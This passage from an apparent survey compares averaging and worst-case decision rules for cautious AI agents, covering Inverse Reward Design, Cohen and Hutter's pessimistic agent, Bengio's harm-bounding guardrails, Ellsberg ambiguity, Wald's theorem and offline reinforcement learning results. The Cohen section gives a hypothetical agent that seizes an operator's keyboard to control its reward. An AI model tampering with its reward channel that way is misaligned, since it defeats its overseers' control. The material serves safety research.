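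In Armstrong's example, the agent knows roughly how many variables are essential but not which ones. The existence of conscious minds might be one. If one of 1,000 variables is essential, letting a variable go negative has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying everything of value. This lowers the average by 0.1 per cent, so an agent that maximizes the average accepts the risk for a 1 per cent gain elsewhere. An agent that maximizes the minimum treats all 1,000 as essential and refuses the risk, however large the gain. If one variable is already negative, it will give up any amount of ordinary value for a tiny chance of repairing that variable, so its possible loss has no limit.

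Armstrong then argues that the average can account for any good reason to use the minimum. A designer who fears that averaging will cause some problem can ask how bad the problem is and what it would be worth giving up to avoid it, then change the utility functions to match. Armstrong says he has not fully proved this. He also allows a practical case for the minimum, since people may make mistakes by being too clever when they try to write down all their preferences.

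His averaging agent tolerates some design mistakes. If the designer misjudges how many variables matter, part of the utility function is off by a constant factor, which usually changes little. But if the designer leaves out a variable, or lists an essential one as something the agent may trade away, the agent can lose nearly everything.

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski asks why an average of several slightly wrong utility functions would be safe to optimize hard if each one is unsafe on its own, since the average is also slightly wrong. He grants that the average may be closer to the truth and so withstand more optimization before it fails.

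Demski also points out that the true utility function may be in the mixture and still lose. Let every candidate score plans from 0 to 1, and let the true one have a weight of 0.4. A compromise that scores 0.59 under every candidate loses to a plan that scores 0 under the true function and 1 under all the others, because the second plan averages 0.6. The true function is sure of some consideration only if its weight w exceeds one half. If some plan scores 1 under it, the chosen plan must average at least w. A plan with a true score of u averages at most w·u + (1 − w), so

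u ≥ (2w − 1)/w.

With w = 0.6 this guarantees a true score of at least 0.33, and with w = 0.9 at least 0.89. With w at or below 0.5 it guarantees nothing. The worst case may be rare, since the likely candidates all fit the same evidence and should give many plans similar scores. But Demski expects the scores to be similar mostly for familiar plans and to differ for strange ones, where a hard search may find a plan that most candidates score extremely highly and a minority score terribly.

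Armstrong replied that the one-half threshold applies only if the true function is roughly linear in resources. If the function falls steeply when something important runs out, an agent that maximizes the average will protect it. Suppose an agent divides a budget between the true function, weighted 0.4, and a rival, weighted 0.6. If both functions are linear in their share, the agent gives the rival everything. If both are logarithmic, it maximizes 0.4·log x + 0.6·log(1 − x), which gives the true function a share x of 0.4.

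Demski mentions an alternative to averaging that never sacrifices a candidate entirely: raising each utility to the power of its weight and multiplying the results. In the budget example with linear functions, this also gives a share of 0.4, because the logarithm of the product is Armstrong's sum of logarithms. Armstrong wants designers to add curvature because they believe that human value is fragile, whereas the product imposes it on every candidate, so a plan is ruled out if it scores 0 on even one absurd candidate with a tiny weight.

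Armstrong's answer to Demski's worry about realizability is that he defines human preferences through a constructive process, so they are in the model class by definition. Demski is unconvinced, partly because people may not have a utility function. He would rather have a guarantee of calibration that holds even when every hypothesis is false. If plans with an expected value above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average, a calibrated learner lowers its estimates for such plans. A Bayesian agent may never do so, because it is hard to express "my own scores are too high" as a hypothesis about the world.

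Another commenter suggested that an agent facing such disagreement among its hypotheses would ask its overseer. Demski replied that the agent would stop asking once the answers were no longer worth asking for, which brings back the problem of an agent with nothing left to learn. The commenter then proposed forbidding any plan with at least a 5 per cent chance of falling below some utility threshold, but called the rule inelegant because it needs two arbitrary parameters.

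### When somebody picks the worst case

An agent that averages assumes that nobody chooses the true state of the world to hurt it. A commenter under Armstrong's post describes a vehicle that must cross ground where an opponent has buried landmines, some of them duds. A driver who can't predict where the opponent put them has to reason about what the opponent would want.

Suppose there are two roads and one mine. A mine on the left road always goes off when a car drives over it, and a mine on the right road goes off half the time. A driver who thinks the two positions equally likely takes the right road and expects a 25 per cent chance of an explosion. If an opponent foresees this and puts the mine on the right, the chance is 50 per cent. A driver who takes the left road at random one time in three faces a chance of about 33 per cent wherever the mine is, which is the lowest worst-case risk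 of any plan. But if a coin toss decides where the mine goes, this driver still faces 33 per cent, while one who always takes the right road faces 25 per cent.

Demski also thinks that adversaries call for randomized choices, and he notes that Bayesians can reason about games. The worst-case rule then follows from believing there is an opponent. Armstrong's argument can account for this case, but it helps less if the opponent is inside the system, such as a search process that finds loopholes in the agent's own estimates, because a designer may not know enough about that process to describe it as a hypothesis.

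### Planning for the worst sampled reward

Worst-case rules have gone furthest in designs that take the set of bad cases from a posterior. An early one comes from Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*. An engineer writes a reward function for a robot that she expects to meet grass and dirt, and the robot later meets lava. Literal optimization of her reward might take it straight across. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward as evidence about the true one instead. The robot assumes that she probably chose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the training environment, so

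P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in training).

Here β is how good a designer the robot assumes she is. There was no lava in training, so reward functions that differ only in the value they give lava explain her choice equally well, and the posterior on lava's value stays wide. But lava's expected reward is still 0, as Rohin Shah points out in a comment on a later paper's announcement, so a robot that averages over the posterior has no reason to avoid it. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) infers a similar posterior and does use the average.

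To get caution, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a set of rewards from the posterior and have the robot maximize the worst of them. The size of the set then affects the robot's caution, although it looks like a computational detail. Suppose the posterior on the value of a lava cell is normal with mean 0 and SD 1, and crossing one cell saves a detour worth 1 unit:

| Rewards drawn | Average value of lava under the worst one | Typical choice |
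|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | cross |
| 3 | −0.85 | cross |
| 4 | −1.03 | detour |
| 10 | −1.54 | detour |
| 100 | −2.51 | detour |

These are the optimizer's curse figures with the sign reversed.

The designer also has to choose a reference point. Adding a constant to every option's value under one sampled reward never changes which option has the highest average, but it can change which has the best worst case. If the robot scores everything relative to action 2, that action is always worth 0, and the robot takes it unless action 1 is better under every sampled reward. Using the starting position as the reference encourages the robot to stay put when it is unsure. In preliminary tests, the best reference was the typical behaviour in the training environment, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right choice to depend on the situation. Taking the worst reward separately at each step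 also worked better than taking it once for the whole path.

On small grid maps with 5 per cent lava, the method largely kept the robot off the lava, even when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. The method did much worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into one of the known terrains. It has no formal guarantee, and it also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. They think asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a successor, lists much the same rules: the worst case per state, the worst case per path, or a comparison with baseline features.

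### Acting on the worst of the leading world models

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) provides the formal guarantee that Inverse Reward Design lacks. Its agent has a prior over a countable set of world models and updates it by Bayes' rule.

1. It ranks the models by posterior probability and takes them from the top until together they cover more than a fraction β.
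2. It finds the plan with the highest expected reward under the worst of these models.
3. It draws one world model and one model of a human mentor at random from its posterior, and works out how well the mentor would do in that world.
4. If the mentor would do better than its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that value is 0, it lets the mentor choose the action.

Cohen, posting as michaelcohen (2020), illustrates the benefit of a worst-case rule with two hypotheses about whether reward tracks how satisfied the operators are or which keys someone presses on a certain computer. Suppose the agent gives the keyboard hypothesis 70 per cent. Seizing the keyboard scores 1 if that hypothesis is true and 0 otherwise, while ordinary helpful work scores 0.6 either way. An averaging agent seizes the keyboard, because its expected score is 0.7 rather than 0.6. A worst-case agent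 with β at 0.95 considers both hypotheses and does the ordinary work, but with β at 0.5 it considers only the keyboard hypothesis and seizes the keyboard. The true hypothesis, operator satisfaction, has a weight below one half, as in Demski's case, so the worst-case rule prevents the seizure only if β is high enough to include that hypothesis.

Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent collects at least as much reward as its mentor, and that the chance of its asking the mentor falls to zero. Their safety result concerns any event E that has never happened, such as a catastrophe that nobody has thought to describe. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time by its own action is at most

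(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the prior probability of the true model. The proof imagines a second model that matches the true one until E happens and pays no reward afterwards, and c is the ratio of its prior to w. As long as E has not happened, no observation can tell the two apart, so the ratio stays at c. If β is high enough, the second model stays in the set that the agent considers. Any plan that causes E then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent picks another plan or defers.

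Leike and Hutter used nearly the same imaginary environment to build their dogmatic priors. An averaging agent weights the "hell" by its probability, so the threat dominates its decisions only if the prior is distorted. A worst-case agent ignores that probability and counts the threat in full once the environment is in the set it considers.

The guarantee can require β to be very close to 1. Suppose w is 0.01 and c is 0.001. Limiting the chance of causing E to 1 per cent then requires a β of 0.9999999. A β of 0.95 gives a limit of 5,000, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Cohen and Hutter note that a period of mentor-led action could raise w. But c depends on the particular event, and nobody can calculate it for a catastrophe that hasn't been described. In practice, the designer picks β without knowing how far it limits the chance of a catastrophe.

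The agent's caution also makes it less useful. It needs more observations before it acts, and michaelcohen says that if β is high enough for us to be confident the agent is safe, it might never become much better than a human. Shah adds in his comment that it might always defer. The agent doesn't have to copy the mentor, though. If a mentor chooses by coin toss between an action worth 1 and one worth 0.5, the agent learns to favour the better one. All the results assume that the truth is in the model class, and nobody could run the agent with a rich class of models, because computing the posterior would be intractable.

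The "golden handcuffs" agent, which Cohen later designed with Ebtekar, instead puts the terrible reward into the prior. This is close to what Armstrong recommends, and the designer now chooses the size of that reward instead of β.

### Bounding the chance of harm

Some designs apply pessimism only to the probability of harm and leave the agent free to pursue reward. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, all compatible with the data. One member is right, but no one knows which. If the committee votes, the right member may be outvoted, but the committee's highest estimate of harm is always at least as high as the right member's.

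A worst-case rule has to limit which theories it considers, since some theory will always predict disaster. One such rule ranks theories by posterior probability and admits a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is admitted at every step, and the highest probability of harm given by any admitted theory is a valid upper bound on the real chance of harm. A guardrail blocks any action for which this bound exceeds a limit C.

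Take three theories with posterior probabilities of 80, 15 and 5 per cent that give an action a 0.1, 1 and 60 per cent chance of causing harm, and let C be 2 per cent:

| Rule | Estimated chance of harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the posterior | 3.2% | block |
| Committee with α = 0.5 | 0.1% | allow |
| Committee with α = 0.1 | 1% | allow |
| Committee with α = 0.04 | 60% | block |

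With a large α, the "cautious" rule is bolder than plain averaging, because it drops the unlikely theory that contributes nearly all the risk.

Bengio and colleagues compared the two kinds of guardrail in a simulation where an agent had up to 25 pulls on a slot machine with ten levers, and the machine exploded if a pull paid too much. With α close to 1, the worst-case guardrail rarely blocked anything and the agent often died. With α close to 0, it blocked almost everything. At values in between, it did about as well as averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The averaging guardrail had no deaths when C was small enough. The test was favourable to averaging because the true payoffs were in the model class and the prior matched the way the simulation drew them.

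With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, a formal 90 per cent guarantee requires an α below about 1 in 10,000. The limit C also depends on how long the agent runs. A 10 per cent risk on each pull gives a 93 per cent chance of an explosion over 25 pulls, and keeping that chance below 1 per cent requires a C of about 0.0004.

The committee has one advantage over averaging. Under one theory, the records show actual harm, and under another, they show only recorded harm. The two theories agree until someone or something tampers with the records, so the data never favour the first. A small enough α keeps both on the committee, and if tampering is harmful under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt at it. However, some simple theories will fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how to limit these false alarms.

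Later proposals from this line of work rely more on the posterior's estimate. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using a non-agentic "Scientist AI" as a guardrail that rejects an action when the estimated probability of harm crosses a threshold. Because estimates become unreliable when a question's premise is nearly impossible, the paper adds a second threshold that lets the guardrail refuse such questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) applies the threshold to how much an action raises the log-odds of harm compared with doing nothing. If doing nothing has a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm and the threshold is log 10, the guardrail allows actions with a chance of up to about 1 in 1,000.

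Their guarantee concerns a different danger, that training might produce a predictor that systematically hides harm. They bound the probability of this by multiplying two quantities: the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training error before training, and the factor by which training can increase that share. They argue that both are small if nobody rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. But the resulting safety is relative to the Bayesian posterior, which may miss a real hazard. Whether it does depends on the data and prior, and they say their theorems do not settle this. The committee in the 2024 method was meant to cover part of that gap.

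*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that giving a world model's forecasts a larger role in guarding language-model agents did not steadily improve safety. The benefit varied between models and environments, and the guardrails could reduce the number of tasks completed and were much more expensive to run. The forecasts were not Bayesian posteriors, so the result applies to predictive guardrails in practice, not to the theorems.

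### A worst case that fades with data

A set of bad cases can also come directly from data, without a prior. In his lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, Simeone (2026) describes an agent that records how often each outcome occurred and considers every distribution within a distance r of those frequencies. With two possible outcomes and n observations, the choice

r = √((2·log 2 + log(1/δ)) / (2n))

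ensures that the set contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ. The worst-case value of the agent's chosen action is then a floor that the true average will respect with the same probability.

Suppose each run of a new script gains 14 if it works and loses 16 if it fails, the old script is worth 10, and 95 per cent of runs so far have worked, so the new script averages 12.5. If the designer sets δ at 5 per cent, the worst-case value is 8.1 after 100 runs and 11.1 after 1,000, and the agent switches to the new script after about 316. With δ at 0.5 per cent, it switches after about 482, so making δ ten times smaller increases the number of runs required by only about half. This is a good reply to the complaint that every worst-case rule contains a hidden λ, but it depends on having many independent observations of the same situation. With no observations, the set of distributions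 the rule considers includes every distribution, and the agent never tries the new script. A Bayesian agent would use its prior.

Simeone also shows that worst-case rules are exactly right for some aims. If the agent wants the highest utility it can count on with, say, 95 per cent probability, it can achieve this by maximizing the worst case over a well-chosen set of states. The 95 per cent then becomes part of what the agent wants, much as curvature did.

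### Ambiguity in economics

Economists have argued about averaging over unknown probabilities since the 1960s, in their work on ambiguity. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather win a prize if a ball drawn at random is red than if it is black, and many of them would also rather win if it is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow.

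No single set of probabilities fits both choices. The first implies that black has a probability below 1/3. The second implies that yellow has a probability below 1/3, so black must have one above 1/3. Curved utility can't explain the pattern either, since every bet pays the same prize or nothing.

In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms that allow this pattern. An agent that obeys them acts as if it had a set of priors and valued each option by its lowest expected utility across the set. If the number of black balls could be anything from 0 to 60, the bets are worth 1/3 for red, 0 for black, 2/3 for black or yellow, and 1/3 for red or yellow, which matches Ellsberg's choices. Cohen and Hutter, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, designed agents that apply the same rule to sets drawn from a posterior. The axioms do not fix the size of the set, and a wide set can reflect either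 poor information or a strong dislike of acting on it.

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji separated the two in 2005. In their smooth model, the agent works out its expected utility under each hypothesis, passes the result through a second curved function φ, and averages over its beliefs:

Σᵢ pᵢ φ(expected utility under hypothesis i).

If φ is a straight line, the model is ordinary expected utility. Suppose that φ(x) = −e^(−ax) and that the urn is equally likely to contain 0 or 60 black balls. The bet on black is then worth 0.33 when a = 0, 0.28 when a = 1 and 0.07 when a = 10, while the bet on red is always worth 0.33. As a grows, the model approaches the worst-case rule.

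The second curvature solves a problem with exponential utility, which penalizes a thoroughly tested but erratic option as much as an untested one. Its penalty applies only to uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, so it shrinks as the posterior narrows. Of all the explicit additions, this one comes closest to caution that tracks epistemic uncertainty. The designer still has to choose a and can't estimate it from data.

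Bayesians object that worst-case agents behave badly over time. Suppose one holds the bet on black or yellow, and someone truthfully announces that the ball is not yellow. The agent updates every prior in its set. Red now has a probability of at least 1/3, while black may have a probability of 0, so the agent will pay a small fee to swap its bet for the one on red or yellow. Both bets win if the ball is yellow, so the agent ends up with what it would have had by choosing red or yellow at the start, minus the fee whenever the ball is not yellow. If it foresees the swap, its worst-case chance of winning falls from 2/3 to 1/3, and it would pay not to hear the announcement.

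In 2009, Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued that Ellsberg's choices may come from misapplying ordinary rules of thumb, since outside a laboratory, a stranger who offers a bet on an urn may well know what is in it. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 how to restore consistency by enlarging the set of priors. In Ellsberg's example, the larger set makes the agent prefer red or yellow from the start, which removes the choice that the theory was meant to explain.

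Gilboa, Schmeidler and Andrew Postlewaite replied that rationality requires more than consistency. An agent with no grounds for a precise probability does not become more reasonable by inventing one. This is a fair point about beliefs, but a designer still has to specify what the agent should do, and an agent that gives something up to avoid true information is hard to defend.

### Wald's theorem

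In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald proved the complete class theorem, which both sides cite. He described a decision rule by its average loss in each possible state of the world. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. According to the theorem, under certain conditions, every admissible rule is Bayesian for some prior or a limit of such rules.

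With finitely many states, the argument is short.

1. Plot each rule as a point whose coordinates are its average losses in the different states. An agent can toss a coin to choose between two rules, so the points form a convex shape, one without dents.
2. An admissible rule lies on the lower edge of this shape, since no point is better in one coordinate without being worse in another.
3. A flat surface can touch a convex shape at any point of its edge. On the lower edge, the surface gives each state a weight of zero or more, and no rule has a lower weighted loss than the one at the point of contact.
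4. Scaled to add up to one, the weights are a prior, and the rule minimizes expected loss under it.

In the two-road example, a driver who takes the left road a third of the time has an average loss of 1/3 wherever the mine is. The matching prior puts the mine on the left with probability 1/3, which gives the two roads the same expected loss. Statisticians call this the least favourable prior, and it is also the opponent's best way to place the mine.

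With infinitely many states, some sensible rules are only limits of Bayes rules. For example, when the noise is normal, estimating an unknown quantity by its measured value is admissible, but no proper prior justifies it exactly. The shrinkage formula approaches this estimate only as the prior's SD grows without limit.

Armstrong's side takes the theorem to mean that a good worst-case rule is already an average under some prior. If a rule is neither an average under any prior nor a limit of such averages, another rule does at least as well in every state and better in some. The Ellsberg agent that pays to swap its bet is an example, because choosing red or yellow at the start would never be worse and would usually save the fee. On this view, the designer might as well write down the prior and discuss it.

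Critics reply that admissibility is a weak requirement. Reckless rules and rules that almost never act can both be admissible, so being Bayesian does not make an agent careful, and any caution comes from the choice of prior. Admissibility also compares rules only on the states in the model class, so the theorem guarantees nothing when the true state is outside it.

The prior it supplies doesn't have to be anyone's belief. In the keyboard example, the agent's posterior gives the keyboard hypothesis 70 per cent, but by doing the ordinary work the agent behaves like an averaging agent that gives it less than 60. The matching prior can also change with facts that have no bearing on which hypothesis is true. If nine out of ten mines on the right road were duds instead of half, the prior that justifies the worst-case driver's choice would put the mine on the left with probability 1/11 instead of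 1/3. That makes sense if the driver believes an opponent who knows about the duds placed the mine. A driver who thinks the mine is left over from an old war has no reason to change their mind about where it is.

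## Experiments that remove the pessimism penalty

Offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed log, is a practical way to test whether Bayesian decision theory makes an agent cautious without tuning. Most methods penalize actions missing from the log, and someone has to tune the weight of the penalty. If averaging over a posterior supplied the right amount of caution, an agent could drop the penalty and do at least as well.

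Ni and colleagues, whose slot machine example showed how a large penalty can keep an agent on a familiar lever forever, tested an agent without a penalty on 33 sets of logged data. The agent, NEUBAY (for "neutral Bayesian"), maximizes its average return over 100 learned models of the world. They credit Dibya Ghosh and colleagues with pioneering the Bayesian approach to offline learning in 2022. Ghosh's group treated offline learning as a problem of hidden information, since the agent cannot see which of the environments that fit the log it is in. The best policy needs a memory, because what happens after the agent starts acting helps it work out which one it is in. Several other methods with a Bayesian motivation kept a penalty.

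### How an agent can do without a penalty

In the slot machine example, the log contains only pulls of a lever that pays half the time, and the agent now has 100 pulls. Suppose every payout rate for the other lever is equally likely. The agent pulls that lever ten times, stays with it if it pays more than five times, and otherwise returns to the known lever. This strategy wins about 60 units on average, compared with 50 for never leaving the known lever and 62.5 for knowing the better lever from the start. If the other lever pays 10 per cent of the time, the strategy wins about 4 units less than staying on the known lever, and if it pays 90 per cent of the time, about 40 more.

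IQL and similar methods judge each situation only by the best action that the log contains for it. Ni and colleagues also prove that this is equivalent to believing that any other action leads to the worst possible reward at every later step. If the lowest possible reward is −1 and the discount factor is 0.99, every unlogged action is then worth −100. Leike and Hutter used such a "hell" to build their dogmatic priors.

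NEUBAY replaces this assumption with a spread of possibilities.

1. It trains 100 neural networks on the log, each of which predicts the next state and the reward. They tend to agree where the log has plenty of data and to disagree elsewhere. Together they stand in for a posterior, with a weight of 1 per cent each.
2. To generate simulated experience, it starts from a random moment in the log, draws one network and keeps that network for the whole run. Many earlier methods drew a new network at every step. That loses the effect in the earlier example of a two-step plan, which was likelier to succeed when both steps shared one unknown probability.
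3. It trains a policy on a mixture of logged and simulated experience. The policy has a memory that can span an entire episode of up to 1,000 steps, so early events can change how it acts later.

Without a penalty, the main danger is that the agent overestimates the value of unfamiliar actions. The agent values an action by adding up the predicted rewards over a simulated run, plus its own estimate of the rewards after the run ends. That estimate tends to be too high because of the optimizer's curse.

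Ni and colleagues' remedy is to make the simulated runs long. Let a run have H steps, let γ be the discount factor, let δⱼ be the error that each one-step update adds, and let ε be the error in the estimate at the end of the run. Measured against the policy's true value in the simulated world, the error in the agent's estimate is at most

Σⱼ γʲ·δⱼ + γᴴ·ε.

With a discount factor of 0.99, 95 per cent of the final error remains after a run of 5 steps, but only about 8 per cent remains after 256. NEUBAY's longer runs typically reached 64 to 512 steps, while earlier methods with a similar design stopped theirs after 5 to 50. Prediction errors build up along the run, however. Ni and colleagues limit this by normalizing the signals inside each network and by ending a run when the networks disagree too much. Without normalization, the predictions in one test began to grow out of control after about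 10 steps.

### How well it did

Scores on these benchmarks range from about 0 for random behaviour to about 100 for an expert. In the first two groups, simulated robots learn to run or hop. In Adroit, a robotic arm handles objects, and in AntMaze, a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze.

| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
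| NeoRL locomotion (9 datasets) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit (6 datasets) | 21.1 | 28.1 (best that also learns a world model) |
| AntMaze (6 datasets) | 28.8 | 64.9 (best that also learns a world model) |

NEUBAY had the highest average score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and three of those gains were statistically significant. It also outscored Ghosh's agent, averaging 82.5 to 72.7 on the eleven D4RL locomotion datasets for which Ni and colleagues list both.

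The averages hide a pattern that fits the slot machine example. Ni and colleagues sorted the datasets by the quality of the logged behaviour and the range of situations it covered.

- On 11 datasets with low-quality behaviour, NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 and did reasonably well on 10.
- On 7 datasets with medium-quality behaviour and moderate coverage, it was among the best on 5 and never failed.
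- On 15 datasets with medium-quality behaviour and narrow coverage, it was among the best on only 3.

When the log shows mostly poor behaviour, an agent must move away from it to find good actions. When the log is decent but narrow, there is less to gain from leaving it, and the networks have too little data to predict what happens when the agent does. Ni and colleagues suspect that their ensemble approximates the posterior poorly in such cases. The failures may therefore reflect a bad posterior and not a flaw in averaging. This defends the claim in theory, but a designer with a narrow log still has only the ensemble to work with.

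### Putting the penalty back

To test the effect of adding a penalty, Ni and colleagues subtracted λ times the networks' disagreement, measured relative to its average over the log, from each simulated reward. The table gives the average score for each value of λ. For Adroit and AntMaze, it leaves out datasets on which the agent scored zero.

| Benchmark | λ = 0 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
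|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

No single penalty weight clearly beat no penalty on any of the four benchmarks. On AntMaze, even the smallest weight removed most of the score. Heavy penalties also made results significantly worse on 6 of 8 low-quality datasets, as expected from the slot machine example.

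On some individual datasets, though, a penalty greatly improved the score. On hopper-medium, which comes from a one-legged robot with a half-trained controller, the score rose from 54.2 to 105.8. It rose from 24.5 to 48.2 on hopper-random, and from 20.8 to 35.9 on pen-human, an Adroit task. Each dataset needed a different λ. With the right penalty on just the two hopper datasets, the agent's average on D4RL locomotion would have been about 86.4, above the best rival's 83.6. But finding the right penalty for each dataset is the tuning that Bayesian decision theory is supposed to make unnecessary.

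The comparison also favours the agent without a penalty. Ni and colleagues chose the agent's other settings for each dataset without the penalty, then kept those settings when they added it. An agent tuned with the penalty in place might have done better. The table is good evidence that a penalty is often unnecessary, but weaker evidence that a well-tuned one would not have helped.

### The numbers that remain

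NEUBAY has no λ, but its designers still had to choose several other numbers.

**The cut-off for simulated runs.** A run ends when the networks' disagreement exceeds a chosen quantile of the disagreement found in the log. The loosest setting allows anything up to the highest disagreement in the log, and the strictest one that Ni and colleagues tried stops at the 90th percentile:

| Cut-off (quantile of disagreement in the log) | D4RL locomotion | NeoRL locomotion |
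|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| 99.9% | 69.6 | 58.8 |
| 99% | 45.1 | 36.3 |
| 90% | 22.5 | 16.7 |

A strict cut-off made the agent severely overoptimistic, even though the agent then trusts its models only where they agree. A strict cut-off shortens the runs, and short runs depend heavily on the agent's own estimate of what comes next, which can grow too high without a penalty. At the strictest setting, scores fell to nearly zero on 16 datasets. However, the loosest setting was best on almost every dataset, so a designer could adopt it as a default.

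The right run length also depends on whether there is a penalty. Ni and colleagues cite ADM-v2, a method that simulates whole episodes. Long runs helped it most when its penalty was strong, and very long runs could hurt it when the penalty was light.

Cutting the ensemble from 100 networks to 20 lowered the D4RL locomotion score from 80.1 to 71.6, and cutting it to 5 lowered the score to 65.9. More networks approximate a posterior better, so this setting mostly trades accuracy against computing power. It is easier to choose than λ, because a designer who has the computing power for more networks has little reason to use fewer.

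Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset. They varied the learning rate of the policy's memory between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 1 × 10⁻⁴, and the share of logged experience in training between 5 and 95 per cent. They think a lower learning rate curbs overestimation and a larger share of logged data keeps the agent from trusting its models too far. They describe the second as a softened form of regularization that avoids an explicit penalty. Both settings therefore partly replace λ.

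Ni and colleagues picked both values by running the finished agent in the real environment and keeping the best result. They note that this is common practice and that competing methods are tuned the same way, so the comparison is reasonably fair. But agents are trained from a log because trials in the real environment may be expensive or dangerous. Reporting the best of several settings also tends to inflate the score, an effect called the optimizer's curse, so NEUBAY and the competing methods would probably all score somewhat lower if their designers had to choose settings in advance.

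### Adaptive, not cautious

Removing the penalty made NEUBAY adaptive but not cautious. On the slot machine, it tries the unlogged lever first. The database agent would behave the same way if it ran an untested script on live records to see what happened.

In a later position paper, Ni and colleagues defend this as the right goal for agents that will keep learning after training. Such an agent needs memory, a willingness to explore and the ability to correct itself. If training drives the probability of an action close to zero, later experience may never show that the action was good. They add that an adaptive agent can still be averse to risk, but the aversion would have to come from another part of the design.

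NEUBAY's memory, which lets it adapt during the test, mattered much more on AntMaze than on the running and hopping tasks. On AntMaze, a version without memory scored 1.3, compared with 43.2 for the full agent. On D4RL locomotion it scored 75.8 against 80.1, and on NeoRL it did slightly better than the full agent, with 66.8 against 64.7. So on the running and hopping tasks, most of what NEUBAY achieved without a pessimism penalty did not depend on learning during the test.

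In all these benchmarks, a mistake only lowers the score. The slot machine's log contains no evidence that the second lever might break the machine, and networks trained on payouts of 0 and 1 are unlikely to predict a payout of −10,000. The ensemble would give such a disaster practically no probability, and the agent would pull the lever. For untried actions the agent relies on its prior. In NEUBAY, that prior is whatever the networks happen to predict where they have no data, and nobody chose it with disasters in mind. Ni and colleagues suggest bringing the penalty back where safety is critical.

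### Choosing settings from the log alone

The agent would be closer to having no tuning parameters if its remaining settings could be chosen from the log. In *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) argue that existing methods rely on often undocumented trials in the real environment. Their method, SOReL, resembles NEUBAY. It learns an approximate posterior over how the environment works and trains a policy on worlds drawn from that posterior. It then uses two measures to choose its settings without further trials.

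Fellows and colleagues use two quantities to choose the agent's settings. The first is the posterior information loss, which is the expected KL divergence between the posterior's model and the true dynamics. They prove that it limits how far the agent can fall short of the best policy, compute it from logged data, and use it to choose the settings of the world model and the approximate posterior. The second is the policy's median return across worlds drawn from the posterior, which they use to choose the planner's settings. The spread of returns around the median indicates how reliable the median is.

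In tests on simulated robots, SOReL predicted its real performance with less than a quarter of the average error of a standard method for evaluating policies from logs. A companion method, TOReL, applies the same idea to other learning methods, including IQL. It did about as well as, or better than, a leading tuner that uses trials in the real environment. These results suggest that an averaging agent can do without hand-tuned settings, but also that a designer could choose a conservative method's settings from the log.

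Fellows and colleagues also prove that, under standard conditions, the agent's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of logged steps, so halving it takes about four times as much data. The conditions require uncertainty to narrow as data accumulate, but uncertainty about an untried action cannot narrow if the model treats that action separately from the others.

The second measure has a related weakness, because it tests the policy only in worlds from the posterior. If all of those worlds overrate an untried action, a policy that uses the action will get a high score. This is like testing the new database script only on a copy that lacks the records it damages. Still, Ni and colleagues name this kind of check as a natural next step for NEUBAY, and it would be better than tuning in the real environment.

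### A penalty that makes up for a poor prior

A small example shows how a penalty can correct for a mistaken prior. Guo (2026, *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes*) studies an agent whose posterior is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that gives every action in every state a mean and an SD. The agent picks the action with the highest mean minus 0.75 SDs. It can also use data from related tasks when they help it predict the current one.

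In Guo's simulation, the agent has four actions. Guo's construction gives them true values that average about −0.22, −0.25, −0.28 and −0.45. The last and worst action makes up only 3 per cent of the log.

The prior gives every action a mean of 0 and an SD of 0.5. If the agent has no data on the fourth action, the estimate for that action stays close to 0. Without a penalty, the agent would prefer it to all three familiar actions, whose estimates are negative. The penalty lowers the fourth action's score to about −0.375, which usually puts it below the best of the others. A better prior would have the same effect without a penalty. If the prior mean were the average value of the logged actions, about −0.26, the fourth action would rank below the best familiar one. The company with several hundred tested scripts set its prior from data in the same way. To do this, the agent would have to assume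 that the fourth action resembles the rest.

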